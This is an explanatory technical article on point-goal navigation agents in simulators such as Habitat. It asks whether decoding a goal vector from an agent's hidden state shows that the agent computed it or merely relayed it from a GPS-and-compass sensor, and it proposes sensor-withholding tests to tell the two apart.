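# Is the Goal Vector Given or Computed? Telling the Two Apart in Point-Goal Navigation Agents

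## What a point-goal agent is told about its goal

Point-goal navigation is a standard test for simulated robots. The robot, or agent, starts at a random spot in a building it wasn't trained in. It receives the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 m north and 3 m west of where it stands, and has to get there without a map, using a camera and whatever other sensors the experimenter allows.

In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out the point-goal task on behalf of a working group that wanted navigation researchers to stop using incompatible definitions. They distinguished it from tasks in which the goal is a kind of object, such as a refrigerator, or a kind of room, such as a kitchen. They noted that reaching a point is trivial in an empty environment, but clutter makes it hard.

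Many of the experiments ran in Habitat, a simulator that renders 3D scans of real homes and offices. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) set the details that much later work copied. Its agent is a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall with four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, and stop. It can take at most 500 actions per episode. A later and noisier version of the benchmark, described in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022), has 30° turns. *GG-Nav* (2026) still uses the 0.25 m step and the 30° turn for agents that search for objects.

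The agents are neural networks that learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward. The reward mostly tracks how much closer each action brings the agent to the goal. It exists only during training, so it can't guide the agent in a test. The usual design comes from *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019). An image encoder turns each camera frame into a list of numbers. A recurrent network takes in this list, a separate set of numbers about the goal, and the agent's previous action, and it outputs a probability for each of the four actions. The network also carries some of its activity over from one step to the next. This carried-over activity, called the hidden state, is the only place where such an agent can keep a record of what happened earlier in the episode.

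In 2019, the best agents Wijmans and colleagues trained with this design failed about one validation episode in a thousand after 2.5 billion steps of training, and their routes came within about 3% of the shortest possible. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that the organisers came to regard even the harder successor challenge as solved and dropped it.

One natural guess about how the networks navigate is that they contain a goal vector, the displacement from the agent's current position to the goal. It is expressed in the agent's own frame, either as distance and bearing or as metres ahead and metres to the side. To look for it, researchers train a decoder, a separate model that predicts some quantity from the network's hidden state. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) ran agents along paths that humans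 had chosen and logged the activity of the recurrent units, together with the true distance and direction to the target from the simulator. They then trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to predict the distance and direction from the recurrent activity, and checked the predictions in rooms that the decoder had not trained on.

If a decoder predicts the goal vector well from the network's hidden state, the hidden state contains that vector. The network may have passed it along from the current input (a relayed vector) or derived it from inputs that do not contain it (a computed vector). A decoder that reads only the hidden state can succeed equally well in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to start by checking what inputs the experimenter gave the network.

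### Success and SPL

Success, one of two measures used in nearly every experiment on these agents, is the share of episodes in which the agent chooses the stop action close enough to the goal. The limit is 0.2 m in the original Habitat set-up and 0.36 m in Partsey and colleagues' work.

Anderson and colleagues insisted on the stop action. Some earlier protocols ended an episode as soon as the agent came near the goal, so an agent that got there by chance counted as fully successful. With a stop action, the agent needs some way to detect that it has arrived. Success therefore depends on the goal vector, because the agent should stop when that vector has become very short.

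The second measure is SPL, or success weighted by path length. For N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) × the sum over episodes of S × ℓ / max(ℓ, L)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and L is the length of the path that the agent took. Anderson and colleagues give some cases. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, scores 0.5. So does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. One that succeeds half the time and also walks twice as far scores 0.25. Since the same 0.5 can describe a reliable wanderer or an efficient agent that often fails, papers usually report success as well.

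SPL has known faults. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that the all-or-nothing success term makes the average noisy, that SPL does not penalize turning on the spot, and that scores from datasets with very different path lengths are not comparable. *StopWatch* (2026) adds that the shortest path is a fair reference only for an agent that has the goal's location from the start, which a searching agent does not. It proposes also reporting a second score that uses an exploring expert's path as the reference. A point-goal agent has the goal's coordinates but not the floor plan, so it can get a perfect SPL only if it never takes a wrong turn in a building it has not seen.

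A variant called Soft-SPL replaces the success term with the fraction of the distance to the goal that the agent has closed. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) treats SPL as a measure of how well an agent locates itself and Soft-SPL as a measure of how well it navigates. This is partly right, since an agent that picks a sensible route but stops a metre short gets an SPL of zero and a fairly high Soft-SPL. But the interpretation makes sense only if the agent has to locate itself. When a sensor supplies its position, a high SPL is no evidence that it can do so.

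### The goal vector as a formula

Take the agent's starting point as the origin, its initial heading as the x-axis, and its initial left as the y-axis. In this frame the goal has fixed goal coordinates, g, which do not change as the agent moves. Let p be the agent's current position and θ its current heading, counted anticlockwise from the x-axis. The goal vector d is then

d = R(−θ)(g − p)

The subtraction gives the displacement from agent to goal in the frame of the start. R(−θ) is a rotation through the angle −θ, which turns that displacement into the agent's own frame. Written out, with Δx and Δy for the two components of g − p:

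metres ahead = Δx cos θ + Δy sin θ

metres to the left = −Δx sin θ + Δy cos θ

Suppose the goal is at (4, 3) and the agent starts at the origin with a heading of zero. The goal vector is also (4, 3), so the goal is 4 m ahead and 3 m to the left, or 5 m away at 37° left. The agent then moves forward 2 m in eight steps and turns left 90° in nine turns of 10°. Its position is now (2, 0) and its heading is 90°. Subtracting its position from the goal's gives (4, 3) − (2, 0) = (2, 3). Rotating the result into the agent's frame gives (3, −2), so the goal is 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right, or 3.6 m away at 34° right.

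The goal has not moved, but it is now on the agent's right instead of its left. A network that stored the first goal vector and never corrected it would have a held vector, which would still put the goal at 37° left, an error of about 71°. A network that kept correcting the vector for the agent's movement, without receiving the new value as input, would have an updated vector.

At the first step, before the agent has moved, g and d are the same pair of numbers, so "relative to the start" and "relative to the agent" mean the same thing. They diverge from the second step onwards. Much of the confusion in descriptions of the task comes from this.

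### Five input conditions

How much of the formula the network has to compute depends on its inputs. The table lists the inputs the network would receive under five arrangements, just after the last turn in the example above.

| Condition | What reaches the network at that moment | What the network still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal vector | 3 m ahead, 2 m to the right | Nothing |
| 2. Goal, position and heading | g = (4, 3), p = (2, 0), θ = 90° | The subtraction and the rotation |
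| 3. Goal and egomotion | g = (4, 3); last step: no displacement, 10° to the left | Position and heading, then the subtraction and the rotation |
| 4. Goal and images | g = (4, 3); the current camera image | Egomotion, then everything in condition 3 |
| 5. No goal coordinates | The current camera image and, say, the word "chair" | Where the goal is, then whatever else the sensors leave out |

The classification concerns only the goal vector. An agent in condition 1 may well have a camera too, which it needs to avoid furniture.

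In Condition 2, the network must still calculate the goal vector, but the calculation is short. Every input to the formula arrives in the same step, so a network without memory could in principle produce the right vector. Finding the vector under this condition would be evidence that the network computes it, but not that the network keeps track of anything between steps.

Memory becomes indispensable in condition 3. Egomotion is the change in the agent's position and heading from one step to the next, and no single reading of it reveals where the agent is. The network has to add the readings up, which is path integration. There are two ways to do it. The network can maintain p and θ and apply the formula whenever it needs the goal vector. Or it can skip position altogether and correct the goal vector itself at every step:

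new d = R(−Δθ)(old d − Δp)

Here Δp is the latest movement, measured in the agent's frame before the step, and Δθ is the latest turn. In the example, each of the eight forward steps reduces the distance ahead by 0.25 m, so (4, 3) becomes (2, 3). Each of the nine turns then rotates the vector 10° clockwise, so the goal ends up 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right. Both methods give the same result, but a network that uses the second doesn't need to represent its position relative to the start. Failing to find that position in a network therefore doesn't show that the network isn't integrating its path. If the experimenter supplies g only at the first step, the network must also retain either g or the vector it has been correcting.

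An egomotion sensor measures how an agent actually moved. In Habitat, the agent can't work this out by counting its own actions, because its actual movement differs from the one it attempted whenever it hits something. Savva and colleagues let agents slide along walls, so an agent that tries to move forward 0.25 m may end up somewhere other than 0.25 m ahead.

In condition 4, the network has to estimate egomotion by comparing successive camera images, which is called visual odometry, and small errors accumulate. If the estimated heading is off by 5°, a goal 10 m away appears almost 0.9 m from its true position, more than four times the 0.2 m success radius. Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent with a colour camera and no position sensor for 2.5 billion steps and got an SPL of 0.15. With the sensor, an agent using colour images reached 0.929 on the validation set.

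The conditions apply to the navigation network, which may be only part of the robot. Partsey and colleagues, for example, put a separate odometry module in front of the network to correct the goal coordinates after each step. The robot as a whole is in condition 4, but the network is in condition 1 with a slightly inaccurate goal vector.

Condition 5 covers agents that search. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) gave their agent a camera, an object category, and its exact position and heading relative to the start. The agent knows its own location perfectly, but it is still in condition 5 because g is unknown until it finds the object. They report that the agent that came close to solving point-goal navigation succeeded only 6% of the time on this task. The object-searching agents in *RobustNav* (2021) also lack a position sensor,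 so they would have to recover both g and p.

### Which condition the standard agents are in

The usual wording of the task suggests that the standard agents belong in condition 2 or 3. Papers commonly say that the goal is a point relative to the start and that the agent has a "GPS+Compass" sensor, through which the simulator reports the agent's exact position and heading relative to the start. A reader could reasonably infer that the network receives g, p and θ and computes the goal vector from them.

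Savva and colleagues noticed that the original definition never said whether the goal coordinates were static (provided once, at the start) or dynamic (provided at every step). They chose static coordinates as the official task, because no real robot has an oracle to update its goal, and treated the perfect position sensor as a piece of equipment. This is a tidy way to define a benchmark, but it hides what the network is given. They describe the recurrent network as receiving the encoded image together with "the relative goal vector". They also say that in the 2019 Habitat challenge the goal's relative coordinates changed continuously as the agent moved, which is condition 1.

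The agent of Wijmans and colleagues is also given its goal this way. Its recurrent network takes the target's position relative to the agent's current state as one of three inputs. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) describes the same arrangement as the agent using its sensor to update the goal coordinates at every timestep, though a few lines of ordinary code do the updating before the network receives any numbers.

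AI Habitat, the project that maintains the simulator, lists separate sensors for the point goal, position and heading in its *habitat.tasks.nav.nav module*, and another that combines all three. It describes the combined sensor as giving the goal's position "in the frame of reference of the robot". In AI Habitat's *Quickstart*, a person steers the agent from the keyboard, and after every key press the program prints the distance and angle to the goal from the combined sensor. Neither the player nor the standard network has to do any subtraction or rotation to get them.

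The sensor names have also changed: Erik Wijmans explains in a change note to the Habitat-API code that PointGoalSensor became PointGoalWithGPSCompassSensor, and StaticPointGoalSensor became PointGoalSensor. The name PointGoalSensor can therefore mean d in one version of the code and g in another.

In the published examples, agents trained with AllenAct, another widely used software framework, are also given the goal vector. Dwivedi and colleagues, who used AllenAct for their point-goal agents, state that the model receives the distance and orientation to the target as a sensory input. This is the goal vector in polar form, and it is also one of the quantities their decoder is meant to predict. *Simple but Effective* (2021), which tested a different image encoder in Habitat, also uses relative polar goal coordinates and ideal position sensing, explaining that without it the baseline agents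 were too weak to compare.

Some of these papers defend the arrangement as harmless. *RobustNav* calls goal coordinates relative to the agent "equivalent" to having the GPS-and-compass sensor. Savva and colleagues argue that without noise or collisions every action has a known effect, so the initial goal location plus the known movements is equivalent to a goal vector at every step. But collisions do occur in Habitat, as their own account of sliding makes clear. Even without collisions, the two inputs are equivalent only in the information they provide, because an agent given just the initial location still has to compute the current goal vector. This difference may not matter when comparing navigation scores, but decoding the vector from an agent that receives it at every step is much weaker evidence that the agent can compute it.

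Habitat users can also choose the separate sensors, so condition 1 is not a fixed property of Habitat. The agents without cameras in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) receive g, p and θ individually, which puts them in condition 2. Anderson and colleagues had asked authors to declare any perfect odometry or GPS. That is good advice, but a declaration that the agent "has GPS+Compass" is compatible with conditions 1, 2 and 5. To tell which applies, one has to find the line in the paper or the configuration file that specifies what enters the network.

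In control theory, the fixed goal coordinates g are called the reference, the state the controller should bring about. The position p and the heading make up the measured state. The goal vector d is the error, the gap between the two, which the controller acts to shrink. In condition 1 the simulator computes the error and gives the network only that, so the network needs neither the reference nor the measured state. An error signal alone can produce quite a lot of behaviour. Savva and colleagues hand-coded a "goal follower" that turns towards the goal when it is more than 15° off, otherwise moves forward, and stops within 0.2 m. It has no memory and no training, and it succeeded in 23% of episodes in one set of scanned buildings (Gibson) and 12% in another (Matterport3D). Their trained agent without a camera reached 62% and 35%, and the one with a depth camera reached 89% and 69%. All three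 had perfect information about where the goal was, so the gains must come from getting past obstacles. Wijmans and colleagues described their trained agent as a "closed-loop low-level controller" and steered it on new tasks by having a second network choose a goal coordinate for it at every step. In conditions 2 to 4 nothing outside the network compares the goal with the agent's position and heading, so if the hidden state contains a goal vector, the network has produced it.

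## Why decoding a supplied goal vector proves little

In condition 1, ordinary code in the simulator computes the goal vector and supplies it to the network at every step. The network builds its hidden state partly from that vector, so we should expect a decoder to score highly at predicting the vector from the hidden state, whether or not the agent has learnt anything. Even a near-perfect score is therefore little evidence that the agent has learnt to keep track of its goal.

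### The information argument

Write o for the current observation (everything the network receives at this step), h for the hidden state just after it, and d for the goal vector. Round d to the nearest centimetre, so that it has a finite number of possible values. The entropy H(d|o) is the uncertainty about d, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen o. The conditional mutual information I(h; d|o) is the amount by which seeing h as well would reduce that uncertainty:

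I(h; d|o) = H(d|o) − H(d|o, h)

In condition 1, d is one of the numbers in o, so o determines d and H(d|o) = 0. Knowing h as well can't reduce the uncertainty below zero, so I(h; d|o) = 0.

The argument holds for any network, so the result is zero whether the network is trained or random. It would be zero even for a network that had learnt to track the goal from its own movements and could keep doing so if the sensor failed. While the sensor is on, no decoding score can show that the hidden state has information about d beyond what the input already supplies.

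The same point can be put in terms of R², the usual score for decoders that predict a continuous quantity. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that an R² means little until one knows two other numbers. The floor is the best R² that anyone could get from a restricted set of inputs, which the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the best R² that anyone could get from everything the network receives. The gap between them is the headroom, and the decoder's score should be read as a share of it:

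share of headroom = (decoder's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the restricted set is the current observation in condition 1, the floor is 1, because the observation contains the goal vector. The ceiling is also 1, so the headroom is zero and the formula divides by zero. A decoder that gets an R² of 0.95 from the hidden state is slightly less accurate than reading the goal vector directly from the sensor.

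There is a complication, which is that the information argument seems to prove too much. In condition 2 the network receives the goal's fixed coordinates g, its own position p and its heading θ. These also determine d, so H(d|o) is zero there too, even though a network in condition 2 has to do a subtraction and a rotation to get d. In condition 3 the current observation doesn't determine d, but the whole series of observations since the start does. More generally, the data-processing inequality states that processing can't add information. The hidden state is a function of the inputs so far, so for any quantity x,

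I(h; x) ≤ I(o₁, …, oₜ; x)

A network can only preserve or lose the information in its inputs, so if we judged networks solely by the information they contain, we could never say that one had computed anything.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions carry the same mutual information about the document's topic, because that measure allows unlimited computation, including breaking the code, but a reader can use only the readable version. The paper therefore counts only the information that a chosen family of decoders can extract, such as linear decoders, which can only take weighted sums. Computation can increase this usable information even though it can't increase mutual information.

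This is the right standard for conditions 2 to 4. A linear decoder can't compute metres ahead from g, p and θ, because the formula multiplies coordinates by the cosine and sine of the heading. If the decoder can recover metres ahead from the hidden state, the network has done at least some of the multiplying. In condition 1, the supplied goal vector already contains the result of that multiplication.

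A linear decoder may do better on the hidden state than on the raw sensor reading just because the vector's format has changed. Suppose the sensor reports that the goal is 3.6 m away at 34° right, and the decoder must predict 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right. A linear decoder can't convert the first form into the second. If it does better on the hidden state for this reason, the network has only changed the coordinates of a vector it received. Giving the comparison decoder the sensor reading in both forms removes the problem.

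### Why an untrained network can pass

It may seem odd that a network with random weights could carry a usable goal vector. A simple recurrent network computes its new hidden state as

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U oₜ + b)

Training would normally adjust the weights in W, U and b. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, but different numbers always get different values.

Suppose two hidden units receive the goal vector, (x, y), and ignore all other inputs. Random initialisation gives the first unit the weights 0.2 and 0.1, and the second −0.1 and 0.3. When the goal is 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right, the input is (3, −2). The first unit's sum is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.4, and the second's is −0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.9. After squashing, the activities are about 0.38 and −0.72. A decoder that undoes the squashing has two equations in two unknowns, and their only solution is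 x = 3, y = −2. This works for almost any random weights, and fails only if one unit's weights are an exact multiple of the other's.

In a real agent, the camera image and the previous hidden state also contribute to each unit, which adds noise when decoding the goal vector. But the network has hundreds of units, each mixing these inputs differently, so a decoder trained on thousands of examples can combine the units in ways that cancel much of the noise. Real agents use recurrent units with a more complicated formula, but the goal still enters through random weights.

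So a random network can pass, but it won't always. If the weights are too large, every unit sits near −1 or 1 and small differences in the goal vector disappear. If the numbers from the image are much larger than those from the goal sensor, they can make the goal's effect too small to detect. Each untrained network therefore has to be tested. In language research, untrained networks have often passed, and Garg lists the high decoding accuracy of random encoders among the standard reasons to distrust a raw score.

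### The iSEE experiment

Dwivedi and colleagues ran the experiment in 2022. Their method, iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts), uses gradient-boosted trees to predict quantities from recurrent activity. They applied it to point-goal agents in condition 1 and to agents trained to find objects, both in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished indoor rooms.

The recordings along human-chosen paths gave about 28,000 samples for training the decoders and about 20,000 for validation. Dwivedi and colleagues also ran untrained versions of the networks along the same paths.

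The fixed human paths make the comparison with untrained networks fair, because both networks receive the same images and sensor readings. An untrained agent choosing its own moves would seldom get near its goal, so its decoder would have few examples of short distances and might fail for that reason alone. However, the human paths also take the trained agent through situations that its own choices might never have produced. The results therefore describe how the network responds on paths it did not choose, and its hidden state could be somewhat different when it navigates for itself.

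Dwivedi and colleagues could decode the target's distance and orientation from all the models, including the untrained ones. When they replaced the sensor reading with noise, they no longer could.

An untrained network has learnt nothing about navigation, so the goal vector decoded from it must have been relayed from the sensor. Being able to decode a goal vector from the trained agents therefore gives no reason to think that training produced it. The noise result also points to the sensor as the source, since removing the sensor reading removed the goal vector.

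Replacing the sensor with noise from the first step does not show that the trained agents were unable to compute a goal vector. A point goal is a coordinate with no visible marker, so without the sensor the network never receives the goal's location. Even an agent with perfect path integration could not work out the vector to the goal, and its decoder would fail too. The fair test is to let the agent receive the goal first and then remove the sensor.

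The noise lowered both the score and what Garg calls the ceiling, the best score possible from the inputs. To show how a falling score can mislead, Garg trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. To weight the studies properly, the network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, which its inputs don't state. A decoder predicted the logarithm of the studies' total precision from the hidden states with an R² of 0.64. On data in which most of the variation was sampling error, the R² fell to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the headroom that the network recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² was not evidence that the representation had broken down.

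### Distance from the start

In the iSEE study, Dwivedi and colleagues could decode from the trained agents how far each agent was from its starting point, which the sensor doesn't report. This result is harder to dismiss because the current observation leaves that distance uncertain, so the argument about H(d|o) doesn't apply.

They explained the result by a combination of one unit with constant activity and several units that carried information about the target. It's worth working out how much this combination could achieve. The start, the goal and the agent form a triangle. Let |g| be the distance from start to goal, |d| the distance from agent to goal, and γ the angle at the goal between the line to the start and the line to the agent. The distance from the start, |p|, is then given by

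|p|² = |g|² + |d|² − 2 |g| |d| cos γ

If the agent has walked straight towards the goal, γ is zero and this reduces to |p| = |g| − |d|, so the decoder only has to subtract. It can get |d| from the units that track the target. It could get |g| from a unit whose value is constant within an episode but differs between episodes, provided that value depends on the goal's distance at the first step.

This shortcut is less accurate on indirect paths. In the earlier example, the goal was 5 m from the start, and the agent went 2 m forward and ended up 3.6 m from the goal. The subtraction gives 1.4 m, but the correct answer is 2 m. To be more accurate, a network would need γ, which depends on how much the agent has turned. But human paths to a target in a furnished room are often fairly direct, so the shortcut would score well on them.

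On this reading, the trained network stored one number from the beginning of the episode. This is evidence that the network has memory and does more than relay its current input, but not that it performs path integration, since the explanation doesn't require it to add up its own movements. If the constant unit has the same value in every episode, it provides no information, and the decoder would instead depend on the fact that agents near their goals have usually travelled far.

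Elapsed time is another possible source. An agent following a human path usually gets further from the start with every step, so a network that merely counted steps, or whose activity drifted steadily, would allow a decoder to make a decent guess. Garg recommends a series of increasingly generous baselines for cases where no single comparison is obviously right. For distance from the start, a sensible series would be:

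- the step number;
- the step number and the current goal vector;
- both of these and the goal vector from the first step;
- all of these and the complete list of actions.

If the hidden state beats the second baseline but not the third, the network has remembered something about the start. Beating the third would be much more interesting, because it would mean the hidden state reflects the route the agent took. Adding up the actions is a crude form of path integration, so the fourth baseline can score almost perfectly unless the agent hits things.

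A control from language-model research deals with elapsed time more directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains decoders to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder could score well just by detecting the position. One control retrains the decoder after shuffling the labels among states at the same position. At the layers examined in the main text, all 50 decoders trained on the true labels beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

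The equivalent for a navigation agent is to shuffle the distances from the start across episodes, separately for each time step. A decoder trained on the shuffled data can still learn that distance grows with time, but it can't learn anything about an individual path. If a decoder trained on the real data performs better, the improvement comes from something other than elapsed time.

### What decoder baselines can repair

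Decoding studies commonly use untrained baselines, control tasks and conditional probing as precautions. These are useful, but when the goal vector is supplied to the agent, none of them can provide evidence that the agent computed it.

An untrained baseline shows how much of the decoding score comes from the inputs and architecture without any learning. When trained and untrained networks score equally well, as in the iSEE study, training does not explain the score. A higher score for the trained network is harder to interpret. Training might increase the weights on the goal sensor, or reduce interference from the image, because the agent needs a clear goal signal to earn its reward. Decoding would then improve even though the network was still relaying the vector. A gap between the two networks in condition 1 therefore shows that training changed how well the network passes on the goal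 vector. The baseline is also harder to interpret for quantities that depend on memory, because a random recurrent network can hold traces of past inputs as well as the current one.

Control tasks test how much of a decoder's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn the task rather than from information in the network's activity. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their examples come from language, where a decoder meant to detect a word's grammatical role from a network's activity might instead memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to check for this. Researchers assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabel the whole text accordingly, and train the same kind of decoder on the false labels. The decoder's selectivity is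 the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the false one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network's activity encodes the property.

For a point-goal agent, one could divide the floor around the agent into 25 cm squares and give each square a random false goal vector. A decoder is selective if it learns the true vectors well and the false ones badly. An agent in condition 1 should pass this test easily, since goals in neighboring squares produce similar hidden states and have similar true vectors but unrelated false ones. Passing would correctly show that the hidden state encodes the goal vector, but an untrained network could pass in the same way, because selectivity doesn't depend on where the vector came from.

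Control tasks have also drawn criticism in their own field. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that giving each word a single label makes the false task unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best decoder for such a task memorises the list of labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method, which extracts the property by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper had suggested that the method was highly selective. The paper attributes this discrepancy to a flawed assumption behind control tasks, that random labels can only have been learnt by the decoder. The same could happen in the navigation version, because the false vectors depend on the goal's square, and a hidden state that relays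 the true vector also identifies that square.

The choice of decoder matters more in condition 2 than in condition 1. Hewitt and Liang found that linear decoders were more selective than multilayer networks at similar accuracy. Dwivedi and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which aren't linear. If a hidden state merely relayed g, p and θ, boosted trees with enough data could approximate the subtraction and rotation themselves. The researcher would then credit the network with a computation that the decoder had done. In condition 1 the decoder doesn't need to do this computation, so a simpler decoder wouldn't have made the iSEE result more informative.

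Hewitt and colleagues address the problem of supplied information most directly, with a method they call conditional probing ("probing" is their word for decoding). The researcher trains two decoders. The first receives the baseline information and the hidden state, while the second receives the baseline information and zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference between their scores measures how much the hidden state adds to the baseline information.

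Conditional probing differs from training one decoder on the hidden state and another on the baseline, then subtracting the scores. Simple subtraction lowers a hidden state's score for dropping information that the baseline already has. Hewitt and colleagues show the effect in ELMo, an older language model, by predicting parts of speech from two successive layers. With simple subtraction, the layers add 0.20 and 0.16 bits to the information available from the word alone, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 bits with conditional probing. About half of the apparent decline between layers therefore came from the second layer losing information about the word itself.

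Now suppose the baseline is the current observation of an agent in condition 1. Both decoders receive d and can predict it perfectly, so the hidden state adds nothing apart from the change of format discussed earlier. Conditional probing correctly replaces a high score with a zero, which can keep a researcher from claiming too much. But a network that only relays the vector would get the same zero as one that could also update it if it had to, so conditional probing can't detect an ability that the inputs have made redundant.

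Conditional probing is much more useful when the current observation doesn't determine the quantity being probed. In condition 3, the network receives g and the latest egomotion, and neither reveals where the agent is now. A hidden state that improves the prediction of d must therefore contain information from earlier steps. Conditional probing for distance from the start, with the step number and the goal vector as the baseline, would resolve much of what the iSEE result leaves uncertain.

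The same care applies to language models that navigate. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model in grid worlds of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and gives it the grid as text in the prompt. Decoding the goal's position from the model's activity would therefore mostly show that the model had read its prompt. The prompt doesn't include the displacement from agent to goal, so the model would have to compute it from the two positions, much as a point-goal agent does in condition 2. Garg rechecked four well-known studies that claim to find representations of geography, the Othello board, truth and user demographics in language models, comparing their results with what the input text alone predicts. Some of the claims survived, and the text largely explained others.

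### A vector can be used without being computed

Dwivedi and colleagues have good evidence that the relayed vector affects the agent's behavior. They identified units that carried information about the target, and when they removed six of them, the agent's performance dropped sharply. A decoder alone could not have shown this, since a network can contain information it doesn't use.

Removing those units shows that the agent's choices depend on them, but not how the units got their information. In condition 1, the signal runs from the sensor to the hidden units and then to the action. Replacing the sensor reading with noise breaks the first link, and removing the units breaks the second. Both links mattered in the iSEE study, as one would expect if the agent relies on a vector relayed from the sensor.

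Savva and colleagues' hand-coded goal follower is an extreme case. The goal vector determines every action it takes, so it could not navigate without those two numbers. But the simulator computes the vector, not the goal follower. An ablation experiment would therefore show a large effect without providing any evidence that the goal follower computes the vector.

Conversely, a network could compute a goal vector without using it. This could happen, for instance, if a second training objective rewarded the network for predicting its position but the supplied vector was easier to act on. Ablating the computed vector would then have little effect on the agent's behavior. Testing whether a network computes a goal vector therefore requires a separate experiment from testing whether it uses one.

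A network with a working sensor may still compute something in addition to what it receives. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025), which studies policies that drive a robot by setting target velocities, reports learned prediction and correction steps similar to those of a Kalman filter. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object, predicts the new position from the last estimate and the known movement, then corrects the prediction when the next measurement arrives. An agent in condition 1 might predict its next goal vector in the same way. But a good prediction and an exact sensor reading are the same pair of numbers, so decoding can distinguish them only when the reading is late, wrong or missing.

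## Tests that separate relaying, holding and updating

Withholding the goal reading is the easiest test to arrange. Suppose the goal sensor stops giving readings just after it shows the goal 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right, and the agent then drives forward 2 m in eight steps. The goal is now 1 m ahead and 2 m to the right. The simulator still has this vector, but the network no longer receives it.

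The table shows the goal vector that different kinds of network would contain at this point and in two variations on the test. These numbers, like the other worked cases below, are illustrative, not measured, and they leave out drift.

| After the sensor goes silent | True vector | Relays only | Holds the last vector | Updates by counting actions | Updates from sensed motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
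| Eight steps of 0.25 m | 1 m ahead, 2 m right | None | 3 m ahead, 2 m right | 1 m ahead, 2 m right | 1 m ahead, 2 m right |
| The same, then a 90° right turn | 2 m ahead, 1 m left | None | 3 m ahead, 2 m right | 2 m ahead, 1 m left | 2 m ahead, 1 m left |
| Eight steps secretly cut to 0.20 m | 1.4 m ahead, 2 m right | None | 3 m ahead, 2 m right | 1 m ahead, 2 m right | 1.4 m ahead, 2 m right |

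### Removal

In the first row, the held vector is wrong by 2 m. After the turn in the second row it is wrong by 3.2 m, although the agent hasn't gone any further. An updated vector is wrong only by the network's accumulated error in estimating the agent's movement. If the network overestimates each step by 1 cm, the vector is 8 cm out after eight steps. Plotting the error against the distance travelled since the last sensor reading is therefore better than reporting a single average. Over a gap of one forward step, a held vector is at most 25 cm out, so an average over short gaps could make holding look like slightly inaccurate updating.

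"None" is a simplification, because even untrained recurrent networks retain traces of past inputs. A relaying network can therefore look like a holding one for the first few steps of the silent stretch. Running the untrained baseline through the same stretch shows how long such traces last.

An agent that holds its last goal vector should also behave oddly, because the vector is in the agent's own frame. A goal that was 34° to the right stays 34° to the right however far the agent turns. The hand-coded goal follower of Savva and colleagues turns whenever the goal is more than 15° off, so it would spin on the spot for the rest of the episode. If the sensor had stopped reporting when the goal was only 10° off, the follower would keep trying to walk forward and never stop, because the held distance would never shrink. A trained network might behave less regularly, but circling or overrunning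 the goal would suggest a held vector.

The experimenter has to decide what the network receives in place of the missing reading. Zeros are a common choice. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (2026) uses them to remove either the reference path or the depth image from a navigation policy's input. Zeros from a camera are a black frame, but zeros from a goal sensor mean that the agent has arrived, so an agent that promptly stops may just be responding correctly to its input. Repeating the last reading is no better, because the simulator is then holding the vector for the network. Random noise, which Dwivedi and colleagues used, gives the agent a new false goal at every step. The cleanest option is probably an extra input that is 1 when the reading is valid and 0 when it isn't, though the network has to learn during training what that input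 means.

The agent also needs another source of information about its own movement. If the experimenter silences the whole GPS-and-compass sensor, an agent without a camera can use only its previous actions, while an agent with a camera can still attempt visual odometry. A failure to update therefore means much less in an agent without a camera than in an agent with one.

Navigation scores alone can mislead in both directions. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning* zeroed one input at a time. The policy could rely on what it perceived when the reference path was missing. Without the depth image, it followed the waypoints and succeeded mainly on shorter, less disturbed paths. The policy didn't need to remember the missing input in either case, because it could act on the remaining one. A point-goal agent that has lost its goal vector could similarly keep going down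 corridors and through doorways. It would rarely stop within 0.2 m of the goal by luck, but its Soft-SPL might not drop much.

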